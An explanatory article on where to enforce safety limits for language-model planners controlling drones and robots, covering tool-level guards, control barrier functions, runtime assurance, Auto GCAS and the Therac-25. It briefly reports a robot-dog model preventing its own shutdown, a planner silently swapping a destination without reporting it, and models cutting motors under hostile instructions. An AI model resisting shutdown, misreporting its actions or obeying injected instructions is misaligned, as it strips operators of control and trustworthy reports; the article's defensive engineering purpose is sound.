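# Deterministic limits and model refusal in AI agents that control robots and drones

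## Where a limit can sit between a language model and a motor

In an AI agent that controls a robot or drone, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, turns a person's request into commands. Software and electronics on the machine then carry them out. A wrong command can injure someone or break something, so builders set limits, such as keeping a drone within a site or capping the force an arm can apply. They can enforce a limit with code or circuits outside the model, rely on the model to refuse, or do both. Machine builders have long used outside enforcement. An interlock, for example, prevents an action until a stated condition holds, such as a safety gate being closed. Relying on the model is a recent approach that comes from chatbots, which developers train to refuse certain requests.

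The *planner* is the language model that turns a request into a sequence of structured commands, known as *tool calls*. The *controller* is the software that converts a command into motor signals many times a second. The *integrator* is the firm that combines a model, a machine and software into a product.

Suppose, for example, that a drone inspects buildings on an industrial site. Its planner has one tool, `fly_to(x, y, z, speed)`, where x and y are the position on the site map and z is the height, all in metres, and speed is in metres per second. The integrator wants the drone to stay within the site's 200 by 100 metre rectangle, below a height of 40 metres, and at least 10 metres from people.

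### The path of one order

The operator types a request to look at the north wall of the boiler house. The request first goes to a host application, the program that runs the conversation. The host adds descriptions of the tools and a system prompt, the standing text that an integrator places ahead of every conversation, and sends everything to the model. A filter in the host could reject a request because of its wording or sender, but it has no data on where the drone is. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a working system, DroneServer, that handles such requests in much the same way, though it offers the planner 98 tools instead of one.

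The planner receives this text, along with any telemetry or images the host supplies, and replies with a tool call such as `fly_to(120, 85, 12, 3)` or with a refusal. Later stages don't receive the purpose of the flight in words unless the integrator passes it on. But the planner is slow. In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) put a language model in charge of a simulated drone and ground rover and measured average planning times of 1.2 to 3.0 seconds. A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 15 metres in three seconds. Some facts are also unavailable when the planner writes its plan. In their search mission, the rover had to travel to a victim whom the drone had not yet found.

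The tool is ordinary code that receives four numbers. It can compare them with the site map and the height limit, look up the drone's present position, and refuse the call before anything reaches the aircraft. DroneServer runs each call through a fixed series of checks, including the caller's permissions, bounds on altitude and speed, and a geofence, a boundary in coordinates that triggers a warning or that the vehicle's software will not let it cross. The checks take a median of 0.12 milliseconds. The tool normally does not receive the user's request, however. When Liu and colleagues asked for a cube to go to a "rooftop helipad" that was not among the system's known locations, a planner with the full list substituted a known drop-off point without reporting the change. A check on the location alone would have passed it. Their software caught the swap because it also compared the destination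 with the user's request. Because a flight can be physically safe even if nobody ordered it, *AuthGuard-R* (2026) adds a separate gate that checks whether a command belongs to the mission an authorised operator signed.

The controller on the aircraft turns the target into motor speeds. In DroneServer, the autopilot does this. Its stabilising loops run hundreds of times a second and do not depend on the model or the network. The controller has fresh measurements of position, speed and tilt, so it can brake if a gust pushes the drone towards the fence long after the tool accepted the call. Control barrier functions and runtime assurance, two methods of keeping a machine inside a safe region, work at this level.

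The last place for a limit is the motor drive, the electronics that feed current to each motor. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, draw the line between software and hardware here, at the device drivers and low-level signals such as pulse-width modulation, in which the width of an electrical pulse sets the power. A circuit in the motor drive can cap or cut the current. It has no map, so it can't apply limits based on location, and cutting the current to a flying drone makes it fall.

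Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single checkpoint can certify a machine's safety, because different checks become possible at different times. Before the machine observes the world, a check can compare a plan only with instructions and policy. Once sensors have produced an estimate of the surroundings, a check can test whether the machine should be working in them at all. The trajectory itself can be tested only during motion. This is a position paper, and its proof depends on how it defines the kinds of safety, but the order is hard to dispute, because a planner working before takeoff cannot detect a person who walks round the corner of the boiler house afterwards.

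Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, describe vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements. These models make no tool calls that could be inspected, so outside limits can apply only to the movements. Other planners have several paths to the motors. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) studies planners that write and run their own programs and have a command shell and a file system as well as the robot interface.

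### Two kinds of enforcement

A *deterministic guard* is code or a circuit outside the model that always gives the same decision for the same command and the same sensed state. For the inspection drone it might allow a call only if

0 ≤ x ≤ 200, 0 ≤ y ≤ 100, 0 ≤ z < 40 and d ≥ 10,

where d is the distance in metres between the drone's route and the nearest person its sensors have detected. *Model-based enforcement* is reliance on a language model to judge a request and decline it. That model may be the planner or a second model that reviews the planner's output.

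In the condition on d, the comparison with 10 is deterministic, but d comes from a camera and probably from a neural network that detects people in images. If the network misses someone, the guard will allow the call, and will do so every time it gets the same reading. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their check returns yes or no about an estimated state, and they deal with the uncertainty when estimating that state.

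Liu and colleagues tested how much it matters where rules are enforced. They gave one model, gpt-5.4-mini, the same prompt, including the rules, in two arrangements. In one, its commands went straight to the robots; in the other, code first checked each command against the rules. They ran 20 simulated missions and planted a fault in eight of them, such as a robot marked unavailable or a corrupted position. Commands that should never have reached a robot made up 23 per cent of steps without the check and none with it. All eight faults got through without the check, and six of them caused a robot to move.

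The zero is less informative than the 23 per cent, because the researchers planted faults that their rules covered, and code that applies a rule will catch the cases the rule names. The 23 per cent, though, comes from one small model and few missions. In two of those missions, the user asked for a destination outside the permitted area, and the planner copied it into the plan even though its prompt gave the area's limits. Other faults arose only after planning, so no prompt could have included a warning about them.

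### Repeatable, predictable and correct

Repeatability, predictability and correctness are different properties, and the common remark that code is deterministic and a language model is not conflates them. A system is *repeatable* if the same input gives the same output, *predictable* if someone can state in advance what it will do with an input it has never received, and *correct* if the rule it follows is the right one.

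A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but the same prompt often still gives different text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at this setting gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth; both are small models from 2024. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of the effect to how servers do arithmetic. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits, and a server that groups several customers' requests into a batch may add in an order that depends on the batch's size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in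 the last digit can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores, and in a tool call those tokens could be two different heights.

Engineers can remove this variation. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), repeated requests produced identical output, token for token, when each ran alone with the server's cache of earlier computations switched off. An integrator who controls the hardware can therefore make a planner repeatable, but has less assurance with a rented model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that the provider may change the model behind the same name.

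A model can be repeatable without being predictable. Suppose the drone's planner always answers a request to "look at" the north wall with the same safe call. The integrator still has to run the model to find out how it responds to a request to "check" the wall, or to any other wording an operator might use. By contrast, anyone who reads the guard's rule, z < 40, can tell what the guard will do at any height.

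A guard can be repeatable and predictable and still enforce the wrong rule. Suppose the drone takes off from the roof of a 25-metre building and its software measures z from the takeoff point. The guard will pass every call with z = 35, as its author intended, and the drone will fly 60 metres above the ground. Ramos Silva and Burke ran into errors of this kind five times in their own code, which mixed heights above sea level, heights above the launch point and a convention in which values increase downwards. "20 m above home" became a command to fly underground. Mathematical proof does not solve the problem. The guard in *Agenra* (2026), built for software agents, has proofs for its core functions but cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

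### The reference monitor

The question of where to put a check arose in computer security half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined how people with different security clearances could share one computer when one of them might be hostile. It describes a *reference monitor*, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what it may use. The mechanism must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", with some assurance that the tests are complete.

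Anderson gives a Honeywell computer of the time as an example of failure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but this check was not always invoked, because most of the operating system, GCOS III, ran with it suspended even while doing work for a user. If GCOS III itself were treated as the monitor, someone would have to verify 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged too many.

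In a robot, the planner takes the place of the hostile user. Ramos Silva and Burke call their planner an untrusted commander and their guard a reference monitor.

Suppose first that the height limit is a sentence in the system prompt. The sentence accompanies every request, but nothing forces the output to depend on it. It is also not tamper-proof, because the model receives it as text along with users' messages and stored documents. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that a model cannot verify from the content of stored text whether a claim of authority in it is genuine. The mechanism that applies the limit is also large, because it is the whole model. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that Kim and colleagues describe, has 7 billion parameters, and Ramos Silva and Burke regard certifying a language model that commands an aircraft as an open problem.

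A guard in the tool can meet Anderson's requirements only if every route to the motors passes through it and the planner cannot change its code, settings or map. A planner with a command shell may have another route, in which case a guard inside `fly_to` covers only the flights that use `fly_to`. Each added tool can also create another route. DroneServer had two tools that could cut the motors, and only one of them required confirmation until its builders noticed. The guard's comparisons are few enough that they can be tested completely, but the server and operating system they run on cannot.

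A current limiter in the motor drive does best on all these counts. The motor's power passes through it, software cannot rewrite its circuit, and an engineer can test it on a bench. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software platform for robots, accordingly treats the device's own safeguards as its most authoritative layer. But none of the inspection drone's limits is on current. Limits placed closer to the motor are harder to evade but can restrict fewer things.

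Anderson also lists the concept's assumptions: the system has identified its users, its communications are secure and its hardware works. For a drone, one would also have to assume that its sensors are accurate.

### What should depend on the model

Some researchers hold that safety must not depend on the model being right. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), a deterministic policy outside the model is already the dominant defence for language-model agents. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) puts its robot's safety checks in code that the model "can neither skip nor persuade". Kim and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. Training improves a model's typical behaviour, but it doesn't stop a bad decision from reaching the motors when the model meets something new. Catastrophes are also rare in real-world data, so models learn least about the worst failures. Simulated trials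 of DroneServer with hostile instructions offer some evidence. Some models eventually cut the motors despite the confirmation step, but the limits on altitude, speed and position held throughout. DroneServer's builders say they wrote those tests themselves, and no outside team has attacked the system.

The opposing school holds that only a model can tell a harmful act from a harmless one that looks the same. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of a kettle, where the tilt and the flow of water are identical whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. The roboticist George Pappas, in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, says robots need the judgement to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous "because of what's in the room". *GuardianBench* (2026) tests models on that decision, which its designers say low-level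 limits on movement do not measure. Similarly, a call with the same four numbers can hold the inspection drone at 12 metres beside a wall to photograph a crack or to film someone through a window.

Each school would keep the other's tools. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues for safety that takes account of context, but it also calls for layers of guardrails. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safety as successive barriers, and Kim and colleagues concede that a physical filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous. The schools disagree about cases where nobody can write a rule in terms of what a guard can sense. *Kairos* (2026), which concerns software agents, observes that when authorisation depends on intent, a monitor that can only allow or block an action must err towards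 blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. A drone integrator who distrusts the model can ban all flight near windows, but the ban also rules out window inspections. Allowing those flights means accepting any mistakes the model makes about why someone requested an inspection.

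## Limits enforced in the tool and the controller

If the inspection drone's planner calls `fly_to(120, 85, 60, 3)` on a site with a 40-metre height limit, a range check in the tool rejects the call because the requested altitude is 60 metres. The check is only a few lines of code, but its author can still get them wrong. A failed calculation can produce a special value called "not a number", and on nearly all computers any test of whether that value is larger or smaller than 40 comes out false. If the altitude z has this value, a guard that rejects calls with z ≥ 40 would let the call through, while one that accepts only calls with 0 ≤ z < 40 would stop it.

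The tool could also lower the 60 to the nearest permitted height, which engineers call clamping. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety systems for aircraft and robots, gives the formula max(−1, min(1, u)) for an input u that may range from −1 to 1. Clamping suits a controller, which has to send the motors a command at every step. In a tool, it can lead the planner to plan the next move as if the drone were at 60 metres. If the tool instead rejects the call and states the reason, the planner can write another plan. The planner may then try many calls until one passes, so every call the rule accepts has to be safe.

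Some commands are safe only at certain times. Cutting the motors is routine on the ground but disastrous in the air, so the tool should check that the drone has landed before carrying out the command. This check is an interlock, like the one Hobbs and colleagues describe in a lift, where the doors cannot open while the cabin is moving and the cabin cannot move while the doors are open. For the inspection drone, the integrator might permit a flight only if the site gate is closed and the battery has enough charge for the round trip.

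The tool reads these facts once, when the call arrives. A 60-metre flight at 3 metres a second lasts 20 seconds. Someone can open the gate in that time, so something has to keep checking the condition after the tool has finished.

A geofence in the autopilot limits where the drone can fly. The autopilot stores the boundary as a list of corner coordinates and compares the drone's measured position with it many times a second. For a site with an irregular outline, a common test draws an imaginary line outwards from the drone and counts how often it crosses the boundary. An odd count means the drone is inside. If the drone is outside, or too close to the edge, the autopilot starts a fallback action such as hovering, landing or flying home.

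### Room to stop

A guard that checks only the destination can miss violations along the route. A straight flight between two points inside a rectangular fence stays inside the fence, but it can still cross the prohibited 10-metre zone around a person.

The drone's momentum matters as well. Suppose it flies towards the fence at 15 metres a second, the software takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the drone can then slow by 5 metres a second every second. With speed v, delay t and braking a, the distance it needs to stop is

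vt + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres.

A guard that starts braking when the drone reaches the fence will stop it 27 metres outside, so the guard must act 27 metres before the fence to keep the drone inside. At 3 metres a second, the same drone needs only 1.8 metres to stop, because the braking part of the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

The call `fly_to(195, 50, 12, 15)` has a destination 5 metres inside the fence, and every argument is within range. But if anything delays braking by half a second, the drone travels another 7.5 metres and ends up outside. A fixed margin of 27 metres would prevent this, but the site is 100 metres across, so a margin on both sides would leave a strip of only 46 metres in which the drone could fly at full speed towards either fence. A better rule lowers the permitted speed as the drone approaches the fence.

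Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states, where a state includes speed as well as position. The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment, while the *safe set* contains only those from which the machine can continue to stay within the rules. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is still in the constraint set, but it has already left the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

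For the drone, the edge of the safe set is the highest speed from which it can still stop before the fence. With no delay, that speed is √(2ad), where d is the distance to the fence and a is the drone's braking deceleration. At 5 m/s² and 10 metres from the fence, it is 10 metres a second. The delay of 0.3 seconds lowers it to about 8.6. Above that speed, the drone will cross the fence whatever the software does.

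### Control barrier functions

A guard could wait until the drone reached the edge of the safe set and then brake as hard as possible, but this would leave no reserve. A control barrier function makes the machine slow down earlier and more gradually. The designer picks a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller then has to keep

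dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, so it may not fall at all.

This keeps h from going below zero even in the worst case, in which h always falls as fast as the rule permits. Then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Any other permitted motion keeps h at least as high, so a machine that starts inside the region stays inside.

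For a drone flying straight at a fence, h can be the distance remaining. If the drone approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at no more than 5 metres a second when it is 10 metres from the fence, and no more than 2 when it is 4 metres away. If it starts at 10 metres and always flies as fast as the rule permits, it will be 3.7 metres from the fence after two seconds. If wind pushes the drone 2 metres over the fence, h is −2 and the same condition requires it to come back at 1 metre a second or more.

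*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) compares this condition with older ones. Some never let h fall, so a drone 100 metres from the fence could not fly any closer. Others applied only at the edge, which is enough in theory but makes the control change abruptly there and can make it chatter, switching back and forth many times a second. The condition with α lets the drone move freely in the middle of the region and tightens smoothly towards the edge.

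α therefore determines how early the machine slows. A drone flying towards the fence at 15 metres a second must begin to slow 30 metres away at α = 0.5, and 60 metres away at α = 0.25. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) gives industrial machines a similar setting. The established filters it builds on compute a safe set for machines with many constraints, but usually intervene only at the set's boundary. The paper turns the same set into a barrier function with one adjustable parameter.

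### The smallest change to a command

Most commands already meet the condition, and the software should leave those alone. When a command does not, a *safety filter* replaces it with the closest one that does. If the planner or the ordinary controller asks for u_des, the filter finds the command u that makes

‖u − u_des‖²

as small as possible while keeping dh/dt ≥ −αh. This is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

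If the drone is 10 metres from the northern fence and is commanded to fly north at 8 metres a second and east at 4, a filter with α = 0.5 reduces the northward speed to 5 and leaves the eastward speed unchanged. A guard that could only allow or block the command would have stopped the drone.

Ames and colleagues apply the same idea to a car's cruise control. The driver sets a speed, and the car must also keep a safe gap to the vehicle in front. If that vehicle is slower than the set speed, the car cannot do both for long. Their program treats the gap as a hard constraint and the speed as a soft one, so the car slows down to keep the gap.

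The proof that the machine stays in the safe region holds only if a permitted command exists at every moment, and in this example the drone can reach a state where none does. To slow along the line v = αh, the drone has to brake at αv. At 15 metres a second that is 7.5 metres a second squared, but the drone can brake at only 5. When it arrives at the 30-metre mark at full speed, no command meets the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. Full braking would still stop it inside the fence, but the software needs a separate instruction to brake, which the proof does not cover. Lowering α to one third fixes the example, and the drone then starts to slow at 45 metres.

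Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this conflict between safety conditions and motor limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For machines whose motion follows linear equations, they derive tests that a designer can run in advance to confirm that the filter will have a solution throughout a region. They also cover high-order barrier functions, which most real machines need. A drone's controller sets its acceleration, rather than setting its speed directly as the fence example assumed. Acceleration takes time to change the speed, so the condition has to cover speed as well as distance.

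The proof also depends on the equations that describe the machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model. If a tailwind or a heavier camera reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 32.6 metres to stop instead of 27, and a guard that acts 27 metres from the fence will let the drone overshoot it by 5.6 metres. Wabersich and colleagues handle this by assuming a maximum size for disturbances. Their filter's guarantee holds for any disturbance up to that size, which the designer has to choose.

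Measurement errors have the same effect as errors in the equations. If the satellite receiver places the drone 3 metres too far south, the northern fence is in effect 3 metres too far north. Checking at intervals also introduces error, because the condition applies at every instant. At 100 checks a second, a drone flying at 15 metres a second moves 15 centimetres between checks. A designer who knows the size of any of these errors can cover it with a wider margin. Wabersich and colleagues offer a faster version of their filter that uses a learned approximation, but their formal guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

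### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance takes control away from a complex controller when a limit is near, instead of adjusting its commands. (Hobbs and colleagues also use the term for filters.) The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch selects which controller drives the motors.

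At each step the monitor calculates where the machine would be one step later if it followed the complex controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup. The safe set contains only states from which the backup can keep the machine safe, and the machine never enters any other state, so the backup can always take over.

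The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can change that controller without repeating the proof, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This also helps an integrator who rents a language model, because the provider may replace the model without notice. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller itself.

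The backup must be able to bring the machine into a safe state. A drone with several rotors can brake to a hover. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup may fly it in circles over an area known to be clear, and a spacecraft can move into a safe orbit. Engineers can work out the full set of safe states beforehand, but this becomes very hard for complicated machines. Alternatively, the computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state during flight, but longer predictions may be less accurate.

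Hobbs and colleagues write that the backup controller can be unverified, even a neural network, as long as it only proposes manoeuvres. The monitor tests each proposal, and if a new one fails, the machine follows the last one that passed.

The designer also has to decide when the complex controller gets control back. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the state is safe again. A language model planner could then repeat its last command and trigger the backup again, so the drone would move back and forth at the fence. A *latched* system waits for a further condition, such as an operator's approval, before returning control.

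ASTM International, a standards organisation, used the Simplex design in F3269, its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a later edition also allows for other kinds of filter. The standard discusses aircraft with several recovery functions, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones.

These functions can conflict. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. One approach is to deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft avoids hitting the ground but crosses the geofence. A single system that tracked both dangers could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop. An integrator has to set these priorities before the flight, since no language model can respond quickly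 enough to set them in the air.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe nested designs for unmanned aircraft, with a monitor at each level of control. Separate monitors check the mission tasks, the waypoints, the guidance commands and the commands that keep the aircraft stable. In the inspection drone, the check inside `fly_to` would be the waypoint monitor.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies runtime assurance to the F-16 fighter, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. Like the drone's guard, it checks whether there is still room to recover. It continually predicts the path the jet would take if a recovery began now and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would touch the terrain or a buffer above it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

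In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over around the instructor's third call and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

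Auto GCAS has a good published record. Tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, says in *Auto GCAS* that it has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives an earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, the most recent saved in July 2020. A Lockheed Martin executive repeated the higher figures when announcing a contract for Israel's F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy will start installing the system on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

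The developers and the operator supplied these counts of saves, which leave out any crashes that the system should have prevented but did not. But in a case like the student's, a crash would almost certainly have happened without the system.

The system's first requirement is to do no harm, its second is not to interfere with the pilot, and its third is to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers do not count a takeover as a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a recovery that would clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

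The detailed rules reflect the same concern. Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the jet is too slow for the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffers or switch the system off. Auto GCAS stays inactive if a part it depends on fails, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground.

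These rules suit a machine whose pilot usually knows better than the automation. When a language model is the planner, the integrator has less reason to trust the controller that the guard overrides, so the off switch should belong to a human operator. If a sensor fails, the guard should start a fallback action, because an inactive guard would leave the planner without any limit. But the pilots' complaint about false recoveries still applies, because an operator tired of false blocks can also switch a guard off. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift designers can accept more false alarms, since people can nearly always take the stairs.

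### Robot arms near people

Unlike a drone, an industrial arm usually becomes safe when its motors stop, and the rules for arms make use of this. ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification on robots that share a workspace with people, and gives integrators two main methods for shared workspaces.

*Speed and separation monitoring* uses sensors to measure the distance between the arm and a person, slows the arm as the person comes nearer, and stops it before contact. The required distance is calculated like the drone's stopping distance from a fence, except that the person can also move towards the arm. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre a second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop. It travels 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.2 metres while braking. A person walking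 towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in the same half second. The arm therefore has to start reacting when the person is at least 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error.

*Power and force limiting* permits contact but limits how hard the arm can press or strike. The limits vary by body part and are stricter for a hand trapped against a table than for a brief knock. A simple model treats the struck hand as a mass on a spring. The peak force is v√(μk), where v is the speed at contact, μ combines the masses of the arm and the hand, and k is the stiffness of the hand. With μ = 0.57 kilograms and k = 75,000 newtons per metre, contact at half a metre a second gives about 100 newtons, and contact at 1 metre a second about 200. An integrator can therefore convert a force limit into a speed limit. Many arms also measure the load on their joints and stop when they meet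 unexpected resistance. A force that is harmless from a rounded gripper can push a blade into skin, so the limit also depends on what the arm is holding.

Both functions must be safety-rated, which means their hardware and software must meet requirements for how rarely they fail and what happens when a part breaks. The same speed limit set in the robot's ordinary program would not qualify. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades such functions by performance level, from a to e, each with its own maximum rate of dangerous failures. It also sorts their designs into categories, such as Category 3, in which a single fault must not remove the protection.

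*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built with inexpensive computers and cameras. It aims at Category 3 and performance level d, but the team does not claim certification. A language model helped turn the text of the standard into a formula during design, but it does not move the arm. Ordinary code applies the formula while the arm is working.

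Their formula requires the distance between the person and the arm to be at least

v_max × T_stop + d_offset,

where v_max is the highest speed at which the two can approach each other and T_stop is the time from taking an image to deciding what to do. The offset covers braking, and they suggest setting it to 1.5 times the arm's braking distance. If the person is closer than the required distance, the arm stops. In a warning zone beyond it the arm moves at reduced speed, and further out it runs at full speed.

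Over 10,000 cycles in three settings, the decision took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average and never more than 58. At a combined speed of 2 metres a second, the arm and the person come 12 centimetres closer in 58 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues call 58 milliseconds the worst case, though it is only the longest time they measured. Their code does order an emergency stop if a cycle exceeds a set time.

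The offset looks too small. The arm in the earlier example needs 0.2 metres to brake, and its offset would be 0.3 metres. That leaves 0.1 metres for a person who keeps walking while the arm brakes, but the person would cover 0.64 metres in that time. An integrator who used the formula would need to add this walking distance.

The prototype has two computers that work separately and monitor each other. When the team introduced faults, a computer detected a stalled AI processor after 2 milliseconds and a drop in the supply voltage after 38 milliseconds. Detecting a sensor fault took 2 seconds because the team had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A computer that had to restart was unavailable for about 40 seconds, while the other kept working.

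This arrangement protects people when one computer breaks down, but if both run the same detection network, both can miss the same half-hidden worker. The tests of this function measured its speed rather than how often it missed someone. The team also tried networks that identify suspicious objects and dangerous behaviour, on a separate workstation. These averaged 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect, well below what a safety function would need.

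An emergency stop is a backup for dangers that the automatic functions miss. When a person presses the button, the machine either loses power at once or brakes under control and then loses power. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The button only helps if someone notices the danger and reaches it in time, so it cannot replace the automatic functions. On a robot arm, the stop circuit can work without any of the software that plans the movements, but a drone's emergency stop needs a working autopilot because it has to make the aircraft hover or land.

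### Keeping the limit out of the planner's reach

Like Anderson's reference monitor, all of these mechanisms must be tamper-proof. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a 2026 test by Palisade Research in which a model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

The mathematical proof also depends on this requirement. Hobbs and colleagues define a runtime assurance mechanism as a function that takes the machine's state and the desired command and returns the command for the machine to carry out. The proof holds for any complex controller, however bad its commands, because that controller can affect only the desired command. If the planner can also change the fence coordinates, the value of α or the reported position, the proof no longer applies. This can happen by accident, for example if the planner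 saves a new map of the site to a file that the guard also reads.

The integrator should therefore run the guard under a separate account, or preferably on a separate computer, where the planner has no write permission. The guard should read the sensors directly, because a summary written by the planner may contain the planner's mistakes. No tool in the planner's list should change a limit or restart the guard. Autopilots often accept new settings over the same connection that carries flight commands, so the tool has to pass on the commands and block the settings. People still need to move a fence when a site changes, and they should do it through a channel that the planner cannot use.

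*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) recommends the same separation for language models that talk to people in homes and schools. It also identifies a trade-off between how many situations a guardrail covers and how strongly it enforces its limits. The limits in the tool and the controller are strongly enforced but cover few situations.

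## How fixed limits fail

Most published investigations of failed limits concern machines without a language model. They are still relevant to robots that have one, because a guard that checks commands against a rule does the same job regardless of who or what sends the commands.

### Software in place of an interlock

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' records.

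The machine fired a beam of electrons. For tissue near the skin, magnets spread the beam over a wider area. For deeper tissue, the machine turned the electrons into X-rays. This required a beam about 100 times as strong, with a metal target and a filter in its path. A turntable rotated the right parts into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the electron position, the filter would not be there to weaken it.

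The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks against this, and circuits that monitored the beam independently of the computer. Its makers had added a computer to a machine that hospitals already used without one. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose not to duplicate all of the older hardware protection, so the program that positioned the turntable also checked its position. In its safety analysis of March 1983, AECL excluded programming errors because, it said, testing had reduced them and software does not wear out. It estimated a 4 in a billion chance that the computer would select the wrong mode, but gave no justification for the figure.

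On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining entries. When the screen showed that the beam was ready, she turned it on. The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and its display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed "P" for "proceed", and the beam came on again.

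The patient was prescribed 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months afterwards. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient, so the centre put it back into use. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient died of the overdose within a month.

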